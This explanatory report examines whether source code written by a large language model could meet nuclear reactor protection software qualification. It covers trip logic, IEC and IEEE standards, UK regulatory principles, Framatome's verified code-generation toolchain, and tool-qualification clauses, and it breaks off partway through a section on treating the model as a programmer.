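# Could AI-generated code pass nuclear safety software qualification?

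## What reactor protection software must prove

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when the plant goes outside its safe limits. Sensors measure quantities such as coolant pressure, temperature and neutron flux (the flow of neutrons through the core, which rises and falls with its power). Electronics or a computer compare each reading with a fixed limit. When enough readings cross that limit, the system "trips" the reactor by dropping control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction within seconds. The system takes no action on almost every day of a plant's life, but it has to work on the few occasions when something else has already gone wrong.

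In older plants, relays and analogue circuits did this work. Many newer and refitted plants use software, and the regulator must accept a safety demonstration before an operator may rely on it. This demonstration is the full set of arguments and evidence that the software is safe (in the UK, a safety case). The evidence covers what the program does, how its developers made it, and who they were. Large language models can now write programs of this kind, but it is unclear whether a developer could still supply that evidence if a model had written the source code.

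In this report, AI-generated code means source code that a large language model wrote. It runs as an ordinary fixed program with no AI inside it. An engineer can read it line by line, and the same inputs and stored values produce the same output every time. It differs from AI that operates in the plant, such as a neural network that estimates core power while the reactor runs. Such a network's behaviour depends on learned numerical weights that nobody can review the way they would review a program. AI-generated code also differs from the output of a deterministic code generator, a conventional program that translates a formal design into source code by fixed rules.

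### Channels and votes

Protection systems measure the same quantity through several channels, each a chain of sensor and electronics that ends in a single output. A typical design has four channels, with separate power supplies and often in separate rooms. The system shuts down the reactor when two of the four channels signal a shutdown, so one faulty sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one.

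Suppose each channel misses a real emergency with probability p, independently of the others. A two-of-four vote fails only if at least three channels miss the emergency, which happens with a probability of about 4p³. If p is one in a hundred, the system misses about four emergencies in a million.

Four channels that run the same program do not fail independently, because they share its mistakes. If an unusual transient exposes a fault in the program, all four miss the transient together, and a fifth channel would too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If the chance of one is one in ten thousand, it is 25 times the chance of failure from independent causes, and the quality of the hardware hardly matters. Common-cause failure is the main reason regulators set such strict requirements for the software.

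### An example: the high-flux trip

A small invented trip function shows what such software has to do. Real ones have more in them, such as signal filtering and test modes, but this one has the usual ingredients:

- **R1.** Four channels measure neutron flux. A channel's trip signal turns on when its reading reaches 110% of full power.
- **R2.** Once on, the signal clears only when the reading falls below 105%.
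- **R3.** The reactor trips when the signals of two valid channels are on.
- **R4.** A channel flagged faulty leaves the vote, which becomes two of three, and after a second fault one of two.
- **R5.** With three or more channels faulty, the reactor trips.
- **R6.** The trip stays latched until an operator resets it by hand.

If the four channels read 111, 109, 108 and 107%, only one signal is on and the reactor does not trip. If the second reading rises to 110%, the reactor trips. If the first reading then falls to 106%, its signal stays on, because R2 sets the threshold for turning a signal off below the one for turning it on. Without this gap, called hysteresis, the signal would switch on and off repeatedly when the flux was near the limit. When only two channels are left, R4 lets one signal trip the reactor. This causes more false alarms but is safer, because if both signals were required,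 a single undetected failure could block the trip.

Even these six lines do not specify what happens if the operator presses reset while two channels still read above 110%, or whether a channel that recovers from a fault returns with its old signal or a cleared one. A programmer or language model that has to fill these gaps while writing the code may well do so without telling anyone.

### How regulators grade functions

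How much scrutiny a plant function needs depends on its importance to safety. IEC 61226, a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sorts functions into three categories on that basis. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position agreed by regulators and their technical advisers in nine countries, matches those categories to system classes and software standards, roughly as follows.

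| IEC 61226 category | Role of the function | Class of system | Software standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principal role in preventing or limiting an accident, such as the flux trip | Safety system | IEC 60880 |
| B | Supports category A functions | Safety-related system | IEC 62138, stricter set of requirements |
| C | Auxiliary or indirect role | Safety-related system | IEC 62138, lighter set of requirements |

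IEC also numbers systems from class 1, the highest, to class 3. According to the scope section of its new software standard, a system's requirements depend on the most important function it performs (IEC, 2026). A class 1 computer that also runs a category C function therefore has to meet the category A rules.

Requirements also vary within the top class. The task force accepts a lighter application of IEC 60880 where the plant needs little reliability from the software. In these cases, the probability of failure on demand (the chance that the system fails to act when needed) is between one in ten and one in a hundred. The task force's example is a set of airborne-radiation detectors that act as a last resort if the protection system has failed to detect a loss of coolant. A primary flux trip must be far more reliable, so AI-generated code for it would have to meet the full set of requirements.

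### The standards and their revisions

Outside the United States, most regulators work from the IEC family of standards. The top-level standard, IEC 61513, covers whole instrumentation and control systems. Its third edition (IEC, 2026) replaced the 2011 edition in June 2026 and adds no functional requirements for protection systems. It emphasizes principles over particular technologies, and calls for complete and precise requirements that engineers derive from the plant's safety goals. Engineers would have to find the gaps in R1 to R6 during that derivation.

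IEC 60880, the software standard for category A, is still under revision. The current edition, IEC (2006), sets requirements for each stage of software development and use, from the requirements specification to operation. A joint edition with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) will replace it. IEC registered the final text for formal approval on 13 January 2026 but in June still listed the standard as under preparation. The joint edition is also not among the standards that IEEE SA (2026), the standards arm of the IEEE, approved between June and September. One stated aim of the revision is to reflect changes in software engineering since 2006, but none of the stated aims concerns AI authorship, so developers cannot count on the new edition to settle how AI-written code should be treated.

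American rules have a different shape. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50) obliges plant owners and their suppliers to run a quality-assurance programme for safety equipment. Three IEEE standards fill in the detail:

- IEEE 603 gives the general criteria for safety systems.
- IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for programmable digital devices.
- IEEE 1012 deals with verification and validation. Verification is the checking of each development product against the one before it, and validation is the checking of the finished system against its purpose.

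IEEE 603 has the force of regulation. In December 2025, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed replacing the 1991 edition in its rules with the 2018 edition (*Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard-603-2018*, NRC, 2025). For IEEE 7-4.3.2 and IEEE 1012, the NRC instead issues guides that endorse particular editions as an acceptable way to meet the regulations. Regulatory Guide 1.152 covers IEEE 7-4.3.2, and Regulatory Guide 1.168 covers IEEE 1012. IEEE SA approved a new edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2 by early June 2026 (IEEE SA, 2026), but an applicant gains little from a new edition until the NRC endorses it.

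By the task force's reading of software development practice, a developer may depart from individual clauses of a standard if it can justify an acceptable alternative to each. A developer can also meet every clause without showing that the system is safe.

### Three kinds of evidence

The common position sets out more plainly than the standards what a regulator wants to see. Eleven organisations wrote it, including the regulators of Canada, Finland, Spain, Sweden and the UK. They use "shall" only for points on which they all agree and "should" for practices that most of them support. The document has no legal force, and their national rules may be stricter.

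The NRC is not a member, though its staff have attended meetings since 2009. *(Availability of) An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (Birla and Carte, 2026) presents the version that the NRC published in May 2026, with two appendices for staff who revise its guidance. The NRC uses it as a technical reference but does not endorse it for regulatory use. This version contains the 2022 text, so it lacks the 2026 revision's updates to the chapters on tools, formal methods and independent assessment, all of which bear on AI-generated code.

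In its 2026 text, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software names AI, along with robotics and autonomous systems, as a technology that plants may come to use, and holds that its positions apply there too. That passage is about AI used in the plant, but a model that only wrote the code is also within the document's scope, because the task force considers development tools as far as they affect the dependability of the running program.

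At the start of a project, the licensee and the regulator agree on a plan for the safety demonstration. The plan has to consider three kinds of evidence: the quality of the development process, the adequacy of the product, and the competence and qualifications of the staff in every phase, including those who check the work. For the flux trip, process evidence would include the reviewed requirements and a record of who settled the question about the reset button, and when. Product evidence would be the specification, the code, analyses of the code and test results from the target computer. Staff evidence would be training records and relevant experience. Each item has to support a particular claim, and the licensee has to deal openly with any evidence against a claim, such as a failed test.

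AI-generated code affects the three kinds of evidence differently. Product evidence suffers least, since anyone can read, analyse and run the code whoever wrote it. Process evidence is harder to provide. A developer can log the prompt, the model's version and its output, but can't learn from the log why the model wrote "greater than 110" where R1 needs "110 or greater". A human programmer's account of such a slip may be unreliable too, but a regulator can at least question the programmer and look into how the firm trained and supervised them. The competence clause covers only staff, so it doesn't apply to a model. The people who specify and check the code can still show their qualifications as usual, but a regulator would have to decide whether that is enough, and this would be much of the decision.

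### The UK's two legs

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) organises similar evidence differently. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), is based on principle ESS.27, which divides the safety case for a computer-based system into two parts.

The first requirement is production excellence, which means the developer has to show good practice from the initial specification to the commissioned system. This includes design to current standards, a modern quality management system and a test programme that checks every function. People who took no part in the specification or design verify and validate the system before installation.

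The second leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the suppliers examines the final, validated software, preferably with methods that differ from the developer's. The team also checks the design and production processes and assesses the testing.

The reliability that can be claimed for a computer-based system depends heavily on the two legs. Without a robust justification, ONR expects the claim to be no better than about three failures in every ten demands. A system with that failure rate would be nearly useless as the main defence against an accident. With the full case, ONR regards one failure in ten thousand demands as the best that anyone can currently justify for a single system.

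A developer could not let a model write careless code and rely on the second leg, examination by independent experts, to clean it up. Where the production process has weaknesses, ONR's guidance allows the developer to apply compensating measures and justify them in the safety case. But the independent examination is meant to confirm that the code is already good. If it finds a significant number of faults, ONR treats that as a reason to doubt the production process itself, and correcting the faults one by one does not remove the doubt.

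### Why testing the finished program is not enough

All this may seem excessive for a function that fits into six lines. Why not simply test it?

Suppose each channel sends a 12-bit reading, which has 4,096 possible values, and a fault flag. The four channels together have 2⁵² possible inputs. The program also stores whether each channel's signal is on and whether the trip is latched, and it reads the reset button. That makes 2⁵⁸ cases, or about 290 million billion. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 9,000 years.

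Testers would instead use a method called equivalence partitioning. The specification distinguishes only three bands of readings (below 105%, from 105% up to 110%, and 110% or above), with a faulty channel as a fourth possibility. That leaves 16,384 cases, which a computer can run in a moment. The method is respectable, but it assumes that the program treats all the values in a band alike and stores nothing beyond what the specification mentions. A forgotten debugging branch triggered by one particular reading would break the first assumption. A clock that counts milliseconds in a 32-bit variable would break the second, because it returns to zero after 49.7 days, long after the tests have ended. Black-box tests will not reveal whether the assumptions hold, so somebody has to examine the code.

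Thorough analysis of the code, or a mathematical proof, could in principle solve this part of the problem by ruling out both the stray branch and the clock, no matter who wrote the program. The task force values evidence that comes directly from the code, which it regards as the most accurate description of how the software behaves.

Even then, other gaps would remain. A test compares the program with its specification, which may be wrong. If the safety analysts overlooked a kind of accident in which the flux sensors read low, a flawless implementation of R1 to R6 would still fail to trip the reactor. Safety also depends on the plant around the computer, on calibration and maintenance, and on later modifications, so the task force holds that a safety demonstration takes more than a proof that the code is correct. These gaps apply equally to human-written and AI-generated code.

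Regulators look at the development process and the people involved because tests only sample the program's behaviour, and a disciplined team is less likely to have left faults in the part that wasn't tested. ONR observes that computer-based systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. It highly recommends statistical testing, in which the tester runs many realistic demands and calculates a failure probability from the results, but it wants the case for the software to rest mainly on other grounds.

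Software whose development the project did not control, such as an operating system that has already run for years in other industries, has one established route to qualification. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software allows a licensee to make the case for it largely from the product. The evidence includes the same analysis of the final code that new software would get, reverse engineering where documents are missing, and operating experience if the records are good enough. The Task Force still expects the software to have been developed with good engineering practice, and warns that this case will often be harder to make than the one for new software. The route excludes software under development, so it appears to be closed to a trip function that a model writes to order for a new protection system.

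## Code generators already accepted in reactor protection

In many digital protection systems, engineers draw the control logic as a function block diagram, in which lines carry signals between standard blocks such as adders, comparators and timers. A deterministic code generator then turns the diagram into source code.

One such product is TELEPERM XS, a family of safety computers from the French company Framatome. The company's brochure *TELEPERM XS* (2025) dates the first system to 1998 and lists more than 250 digital safety systems in nuclear plants since then, with reactor protection among the main uses. The NRC found the platform acceptable in May 2000, according to *Defense in Depth and Diversity Assessment*, Duke Energy's filing on its plan to replace the analogue protection equipment at its Oconee plant. The NRC later approved the replacement, which was its first approval of an integrated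 digital system for reactor protection and engineered safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By December 2011, Oconee's first unit had been running on the new system for more than half a year, according to Nuclear News' *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (2011).

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the platform now produces its code. Both work for Framatome, so this is a manufacturer's description and not a regulator's finding. The paper covers version 4.5 of the platform software, which has two strong safeguards: a program that checks the generated code against the diagram, and a compiler with a mathematical proof. A shorter paper by the same pair, *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026), places both additions within the last decade. They therefore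 came after the NRC's decision of 2000 and the start of operation at Oconee.

### From diagram to C

An engineer picks blocks from a menu of more than 100 types and connects them on screen. Framatome qualifies each type before adding it to the menu. Its brochure describes a development process in line with IEC 60880, with adequate independence between the people who specify, program and test a block. Outside inspection bodies also examine the process and the tests.

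A diagram of the flux trip could have a threshold block for each of the four channels, a voting block that combines their outputs, and a latch that holds the trip.

The generator reads the stored diagram and translates it into the programming language C. Almost all of the code is calls to the ready-made blocks and assignments that copy signals from one block to the next. The code runs straight from top to bottom, and the protection computer typically repeats it every 50 milliseconds. Framatome does not allow anyone to intervene between the finished diagram and the machine code.

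Framatome uses C as an intermediate language because it has an international standard, a restricted subset avoids its ambiguities, and many analysis tools and commercial whole-plant simulators can read it. *SIVAT*, a report by Framatome's reactor business when it was called AREVA NP, describes a test tool that uses the same generator to produce code for simulation.

The generator only writes the code that connects the blocks. A programmer wrote the hysteresis logic once, inside the threshold block, and others checked it. A language model that wrote the flux trip from the text of R1 to R6 would do much more, so the acceptance of TELEPERM XS is only a partial precedent for accepting such a model's code.

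### Checking the C against the diagram

The generator is itself a program and may contain faults. Framatome therefore runs a second program, the verifier, on every piece of generated C. It rebuilds the diagram from the code and compares the result with the original:

- Every block in the code, with its type and settings, must have an exact counterpart in the diagram, and the diagram may contain no others.
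- The same holds for every input and output module, every network message and the signals they carry.
- Every connection must run between the same two points, with the same signal type and the same negations (places where "on" becomes "off").
- Every block must run after the blocks that feed it.

The comparison covers all of the generated C code. If the generator turned a limit of 110 into 101, dropped a negation or left in an extra block, the verifier would report a mismatch.

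The order of the calls is harder to check than the parts list. Suppose block ADD1 adds two signals and passes the sum to MUL1, which multiplies it by the constant 4 from a third block, CO1. Both signals were 1 in the last cycle, and they are 2 and 3 in this cycle. If the program calls ADD1 before MUL1, the result is 20. If it calls MUL1 first, MUL1 multiplies the old sum, which is still in memory, and the result is 8.

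One cycle later, with the inputs unchanged, the faulty program also produces 20. A test with steady inputs would therefore miss the fault, which shows up only as a 50-millisecond delay when the inputs change. Ten such faults along one chain of blocks would delay a trip by half a second.

A diagram can allow more than one correct order for calling its blocks. ADD1 and CO1 do not depend on each other, so either may come first as long as MUL1 comes last, which makes two of the six possible orders correct. The verifier therefore checks, for each line in the diagram, that the program calls the block at the line's source before the block at its destination, rather than comparing the code with a reference sequence. Berard and Kreckel argue that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

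To keep a trip latched, an engineer might feed the trip signal back into its own input through a delay block. Under the ordering rule, every block in that loop would then have to run before itself. The verifier resolves this by splitting the delay block into one part that takes in the new value and another that outputs the value from the previous cycle. Neither part has to wait for the other within a cycle, so the loop is open and the ordering rule works again.

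If all the comparisons succeed, the C code has the same structure as the diagram and follows its order. Berard and Kreckel count this as proof of semantic preservation, meaning that the code behaves exactly as the diagram specifies. The proof assumes the blocks are correct, because the verifier doesn't check their contents. The toolchain starts the compiler only after this check.

The verifier must not share any source code with the generator. If both used the same routine to read the stored diagram and that routine skipped a negation, the generator would write C code without the negation, and the verifier would miss the error because it had read the diagram the same way. Framatome also wrote the verifier in a different programming language. These measures make a shared fault much less likely but cannot exclude it, since two programmers can misunderstand the description of the file format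 in the same way.

### The compiler and its proof

The C code must still be compiled into instructions for the computer's ARM processor. Ordinary compilers occasionally produce wrong instructions from correct source code without any warning. Such a fault would make the verifier's results unreliable for the compiled program, because the verifier checks only the C code.

Since version 4.5, Framatome has used CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved mathematically that the code it produces behaves as the C source specifies. The proof assistant Coq (now Rocq) checks every step of the proof each time someone builds the compiler from its source.

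*CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) states that if the compiler finishes without reporting an error, every observable behaviour of the compiled program is either one the source program allows or an improvement on one, with undefined behaviour replaced by something more definite. Observable behaviour means whether the program stops and what it reads and writes.

Undefined behaviour covers errors for which the C standard prescribes no result. The paper's example is a program that writes to the third place in a list that has only two. After compilation, the value may land in unused memory and do no harm, or it may overwrite the address to which the program should return and send it somewhere unpredictable. Both outcomes are consistent with CompCert's proof, so a developer has to show separately that the source contains no such errors. The project in the 2018 paper did this with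 Astrée, a program that analyses C code and reports every possible runtime error.

CompCert translates code in about 20 small steps, through 11 intermediate languages. Its developers proved the steps of the main translation correct one at a time and then joined the proofs. In 2018 the proof was 100,000 lines of Coq and had taken six person-years.

### What the proof leaves to trust

CompCert's trusted computing base consists of the parts that lie outside the proof but must be correct for its guarantee to hold. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines each of these parts for ways it could let incorrect code through.

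| Trusted part | What it does | Known problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coq's proof checker | Accepts or rejects the proof | About one critical bug a year in Coq, but no CompCert fault traced to one |
| Extraction and the OCaml language | Turn the proved program into a compiler that runs | None known to have produced wrong code |
| Front end and formal definition of C | Turn the source text into the form on which the proof starts | A rare error gave a list three bytes instead of four |
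| Final expansion and printing | Write out the processor's instructions as text | Most of the known bugs, including wrong memory copies |
| Assembler and linker | Build the final executable with other tools | Outside the proof |

The compiler's model of the processor and its conventions for calling code from other compilers also have to be right. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the proved parts. The worst bugs they found were in simple, tedious code in the compiler's final stage, and they think systematic testing could have caught them. For example, a bug in the instruction that copies a block of memory produced wrong code on four processor families, including ARM, without a warning from the compiler or linker.

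Memory copies matter a great deal to Framatome because its generated C can contain many thousands of signal assignments in a row, and CompCert handles each one as a memory copy. Berard and Kreckel changed the compiler to merge neighbouring copies and then split the result into pieces that each fit a single instruction. A proof covers both steps, so the unproved code now only translates each piece one for one. In a trial with the specification of a real safety system on 82 processors, the sections containing these assignments ran 1.9 times as fast on average, partly because the generator also sorted its variables. Framatome has not yet added the change to the product.

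Gernot Heiser led the design of seL4, an operating system kernel with its own correctness proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote him as preferring to check an ordinary compiler's output against the source rather than use CompCert, because CompCert's assumptions about C may differ from those in the seL4 proof. Framatome's toolchain has a similar dependency, since its verifier and CompCert must assign the same meaning to the C code. Plain calls and assignments leave little room for the two to differ, but code from a language model that used the whole of C would leave more.

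### Earlier tools and the SCADE route

Diverse back-translation means rebuilding a specification from code and comparing it with the original specification. Berard and Kreckel trace the method to a 1984 German paper, whose authors did the work by hand and found it tedious even for tiny programs. In 1995 other researchers pointed out that diagrams would make it much faster and remove the need for experts in the plant's processes.

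RETRANS, a tool described in 1998, automated part of the work for the C code of TELEPERM XS. Unlike the new verifier, it also compares redundant parts of the system with each other. But it depends on notes about the calling order in the stored specification, and the generator itself often wrote them. If the generator wrongly put MUL1 before ADD1 and recorded that order, a tool that relied on the record could not detect the error. The new verifier instead works out the required order from the lines of the diagram.

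GET-R1, a tool for a Russian safety platform, has the same weakness but starts later, from the bytecode the compiler produces. Its makers have no compiler that has been proved correct, so their check must also cover compilation. The research project Vélus avoids back-translation. It translates programs in Lustre, a language for control systems, directly into one of CompCert's internal languages, with a proof that the translation is correct, but it does not yet offer the graphical tools that the nuclear industry needs.

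CompCert had also been used in the nuclear industry before Framatome's latest version. Kästner and colleagues describe its use by MTU, a German manufacturer of the diesel engines that power a plant's emergency generators when the grid fails. The engine controller must meet IEC 60880, although it does not shut down the reactor. MTU's programmers wrote the controller's scheduler and hardware interface by hand and designed the control algorithms in SCADE, a graphical modelling tool with its own C generator.

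MTU relied on the SCADE generator, which the paper calls "validated to translate correctly" into a defined subset of C. The paper mentions no separate program that compares each output with its model. MTU's argument holds only if the generator is right for every model an engineer might draw, whereas Framatome only has to show that its generator was right for the diagram at hand, though it must build and maintain a second tool to do so.

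For the compiler, MTU combined CompCert's proof with two other kinds of evidence. Test suites covered the parts outside the proof, such as the preprocessor that prepares the source files. A tool called Valex then disassembled the finished executable and compared its instructions with those CompCert had generated, which checked the assembler and linker too. MTU had switched off all optimisation in its previous compiler to reduce the risk of errors. With CompCert, it could use optimisation again, and the worst-case load on the processor fell by about 28%. Some of the paper's authors work for AbsInt, which sells CompCert, Astrée and Valex.

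### What validation still has to catch

Berard and Kreckel do not present their toolchain as a replacement for validating the whole system, and do not expect it to become one. A faithful translation carries every mistake in the diagram into the machine code. If an engineer types 101 instead of 110 into the threshold block, the verifier finds that the values match and passes the code.

In a presentation on software common-cause failure, AREVA named faulty requirements and faults from maintenance and updates as the dominant causes of failure in application software. Although the compiler's proof covered most of the translation, MTU still tested its controller in a simulated environment and required a test on a real engine.

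A verified translation makes other evidence more useful. Engineers usually run simulations and model checking (an automatic search of every state a design can reach) on the diagram, and the results apply to the running program only if the translation is faithful. Trust in the toolchain also makes small changes easier to justify later, for instance during a maintenance outage.

### Why regulators can accept a code generator

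In its 2022 text, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software required special justification for using the output of a code generator like this one without further review. The justification had to include evidence that the generator accepts only valid input and preserves the input's meaning. Four features of the toolchain help Framatome provide this justification: a formal input, a defined meaning, repeatable output and a diverse check.

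The generator starts from a formal input, a diagram that another program can read in full. The engineer who draws it has to settle questions that ordinary language can leave open, such as the one about the reset button in R1 to R6. To place a latch, the engineer has to choose a type that gives priority to either the trip or the reset.

The diagram also has a defined meaning. Each block type has a specified behaviour, and each line fixes where a value comes from and which block must run first. A translation of the diagram can therefore be proved correct, unlike a translation of an English paragraph, whose meaning people would first have to agree on.

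A deterministic code generator produces the same C code every time from the same diagram and the same version of the tool. An assessor can study its rules once, and experience with it at one plant provides some evidence of how it will perform at the next. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different programs. A developer can keep one of those programs unchanged, but testing it gives little assurance about the next one the model generates.

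The diverse check depends least on who wrote the code. If a language model wrote C from a stored diagram and kept to the generator's strict format, Framatome's verifier could in principle check it as it checks the generator's output. There would be little point in using a model this way, since the generator already turns diagrams into C. If the model worked from an English description instead, the verifier would have no diagram to compare the code with. Someone would first have to write a formal specification, and the developer would need a different tool to check the code against it.

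## Whether an AI model counts as a tool, an author or a supplier

Regulators treat the code generator in TELEPERM XS as a tool, and they have detailed rules for tools. No nuclear rule specifically mentions language models that write source code, so a developer using one would have to fit it into an existing category. The developer could present the model as a tool, like a compiler, or as the code's author, in place of a programmer, or could treat the code as a ready-made product from an outside supplier, like an operating system. Each category requires different evidence, so a model that fits one badly might still be accepted under another.

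### A prompt as the input to a tool

In chapter 1.5 of its common position, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software describes a transformation tool as one that turns a work product into another, usually more detailed one. Compilers and code generators are the standard examples. A model that turns requirements R1 to R6 of the flux trip into C does the same kind of job, so on this reading the same clauses apply to it.

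Clause 1.5.3.8, the strictest of them, requires special justification before anyone uses a tool's output without further review, and the 2026 revision keeps it. The developer has to show that the tool accepts only syntactically valid input and preserves that input's meaning.

A prompt in ordinary English fails the first condition because a language model accepts any text. A code generator can reject a diagram with an unconnected input. If someone accidentally deletes R5, or the file breaks off halfway through R4, a language model will probably still produce a program, and it will probably compile.

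The second condition fails because English sentences have no fixed meaning to preserve. According to R3, the reactor trips when the signals of two valid channels are on. An engineer takes this to mean at least two, but a program that trips on exactly two also follows the sentence. That program would pass a test in which the channels cross the limit one after another, because the trip latches as soon as the count reaches two. In a fast transient, all four channels might cross the limit within one program cycle, so the count would jump from zero to four and the reactor would not trip. Engineers know which program is right because they know the purpose of the vote, which R3 doesn't state.

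A developer could meet the first condition by writing the requirements in a formal notation, which would also give the input a defined meaning, and having a small program reject anything that breaks the notation's grammar. But the second condition is a claim about the tool's behaviour on every valid input. CompCert's developers proved a similar claim for a compiler, but nobody has a method for proving it for a language model.

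### Strong checks behind a weak tool

A developer could reasonably argue that a generator nobody fully understands is acceptable if later checks are strong enough, because clause 1.5.3.8 only bars output that nobody reviews. Under clause 1.5.3.2, the qualification a tool needs depends on its impact on the target software and on whether other tools or processes would detect the faults it introduces. Together, the tools must preserve the required properties of the software, so one tool can make up for another's weaknesses. Clause 1.5.3.7 requires verification of a transformation tool's output, and validation on the target computer, however good the tool is.

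Other standards support the same conclusion. IEEE 7-4.3.2 lets a developer either establish confidence in the tool or use it in a way that ensures verification and validation will catch its defects. Section 14 of IEC 60880 bases the required effort on the type of tool and its potential to introduce faults.

The regulators of twelve countries, including the United States and France, agreed on similar terms in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme's *Common Position on Software Tools for the Development of Software* (2013). They accept section 14 of IEC 60880 as guidance and allow less rigorous verification of a tool where a diverse process or the system's design mitigates its faults. They also appear to waive verification of a tool whose output is always systematically checked, though the wording is clumsy. But they require developers to justify in advance any use of a tool outside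 its declared limits, and they hold that tools cannot replace people where judgement is involved. Deciding what the reset button does takes a good deal of judgement, unlike translating R1 into a comparison.

The reply is therefore sound as a reading of the rules. Whether it works in practice depends on clause 1.5.3.6, under which the developer must identify the kinds of fault a transformation tool could introduce. For Framatome's generator the list is short: a wrong value, a wrong connection, a missing or extra block, a wrong order. For a language model it includes any fault a programmer could make, so the later checks have to cover all of them. Some possible faults in the flux trip show how hard this is:

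- The code tests for "greater than 110" where R1 needs "110 or greater". One test at exactly 110% finds the fault.
- The code contains the millisecond counter that overflows after seven weeks. An analysis of the code can find it, though ordinary tests will not.
- A channel that recovers from a fault returns to the vote with its old signal still on. R1 to R6 do not settle what should happen, so the code meets every requirement, and no comparison with them can reveal a fault.

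With the recovering channel, the gap is in the requirements, so stronger checks would not help. The reply holds only if people write and approve a complete specification before the model starts, and the checks cover all of it. The model then only proposes code, which is accepted or rejected by other means.

Human review of the code is unlikely to be a sufficient check by itself. The task force considers manual verification of a tool's output difficult and a source of further uncertainty. It also warns that even a certified tool may not give enough confidence without complementary evidence, such as independent checks of its output. On this point, a language model differs from an ordinary code generator only in degree. According to the 2026 text, qualification standards will sometimes lag behind new tools, so a developer can't assume a suitable procedure exists.

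### Model versions and quality records

Several duties in chapter 1.5 apply to the tool itself, no matter how good the later checks are. A compiler's vendor and users can meet these duties fairly easily.

| Duty | For a compiler | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The user understands the tool's built-in assumptions and limits | The language standard and the manual set them out | Nobody can list them in full |
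| The vendor informs users of all anomalies | A list of known defects for each version | Any wrong program from any user could count, so a complete list is impossible |
| The developer analyses how a new version affects the safety demonstration | Release notes, then a repeat of the test suite | Retraining can change the response to any prompt |
| The regulator can see the manufacturer's quality assurance documents | Test reports, defect records, release procedures | Records of training data, training and evaluation, which AI companies often keep secret |

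The duty to analyse a new version of a tool applies only where the safety demonstration depends on that tool. If a developer claims that the model's code is right because the model is reliable, a new version undermines that claim, and the developer must repeat much of the work. If the developer relies only on checks of the code itself, it can replace the model without changing the argument for code that has already passed.

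Non-repeatable output also matters less, because a project can generate the trip function once, place the source file under configuration control and never run the prompt again. Modifications are harder. Suppose the plant wants to lower the trip limit from 110% to 108% ten years later. An engineer can change one number in the stored code, which is easy to analyse. But if someone edits R1 and asks a newer model to regenerate the whole function, the result may differ throughout, and the developer has to verify it as a new program. The task force requires a written impact analysis listing the parts affected by each software change, and for a regenerated program this might mean listing every part.

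The developer would still need a record of how the code was generated. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme recommends recording a tool's parameters, because a fault may originate in the source code, the tool or the parameters, and the record helps to assess common-cause failure. For a language model, the parameters would include the exact version, the full prompt and any files supplied with it, and the settings that control random choice. A company that offers a model only over the internet may change or withdraw it, and the developer could then no longer run the recorded version. A developer that downloads an open-weight model, whose numerical weights are public, can archive it with the project.

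Access to quality records is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Clause 1.5.3.4 covers the manufacturer's documents for tools used in developing the target software, whether or not the safety demonstration relies on the tool. A developer might argue that clause 1.5.3.1 allows some flexibility, because under it the developer first determines what qualification each tool needs and then applies the other clauses accordingly. If the safety demonstration relies entirely on checks of the generated code, the regulator might ask little about how the AI company trained its model. No regulator has yet ruled on this argument, and the plain wording is against it. Open weights do not solve the problem, because they contain no record of how the company chose its training data or handled defects.

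### Qualifying a model by looking inside it

If researchers could read a model's internal workings, a developer might be able to qualify the model directly and rely less on later checks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's output by tracing the computations inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (Lee, 2025) proposes a method of this kind.

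Lee further trained Gemma 3, a small open model from Google with one billion parameters, on questions and answers about boiling water reactors. He then picked six neurons (single computing units) in one late layer, choosing from those whose average activity the training had changed most. To see what they did, he set their outputs to zero and compared the model's answers with reference answers using BLEU, a score of how closely the wording matches.

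The training had raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150. Switching off all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. This drop was statistically significant but removed less than a tenth of the gain, so most of what the model had learned must lie elsewhere. Lee links one of the six, neuron 176, to the logic of emergency procedures because the model gave a nonsensical answer without it. Removing that neuron made no statistically significant difference to the overall score.

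He suggests that a developer could record the normal activity of such groups of neurons during qualification, which he considers consistent with IEEE 7-4.3.2. Operators and regulators could then watch for deviations and retest the model after changes to the plant. He acknowledges that BLEU doesn't measure factual accuracy and that the method needs trials on other models.

The experiment tested answers to questions, not program code, and the proposal suits a model that advises operators while the plant is running. A model that wrote the flux trip would have finished its work before the plant started up. Unusual activity in the network during generation might give the developer reason to check a particular function more closely, but normal activity would not show that the function was right. The developer can examine the code itself, which is far easier to analyse than the network that produced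 it.

A Canadian thesis, *Qualifying and Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Software Systems* (2024), proposes adding interpretability to the qualification of AI software under the Canadian standard CSA N290.14. It also proposes examining how varied the data is and which input features matter most to the output. These methods, too, are for software that contains AI.

### The model in the programmer's place

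If a model were treated as a programmer, most of the difficulties with prompts and repeatability would disappear, because programmers don't undergo tool qualification and nobody expects two of them to write identical code. But regulators have other requirements for the people who write safety software. The task force requires the licensee, its suppliers and its subcontractors each to provide evidence of safety culture, clear responsibilities, adequate resources, competence and protection against project pressure.

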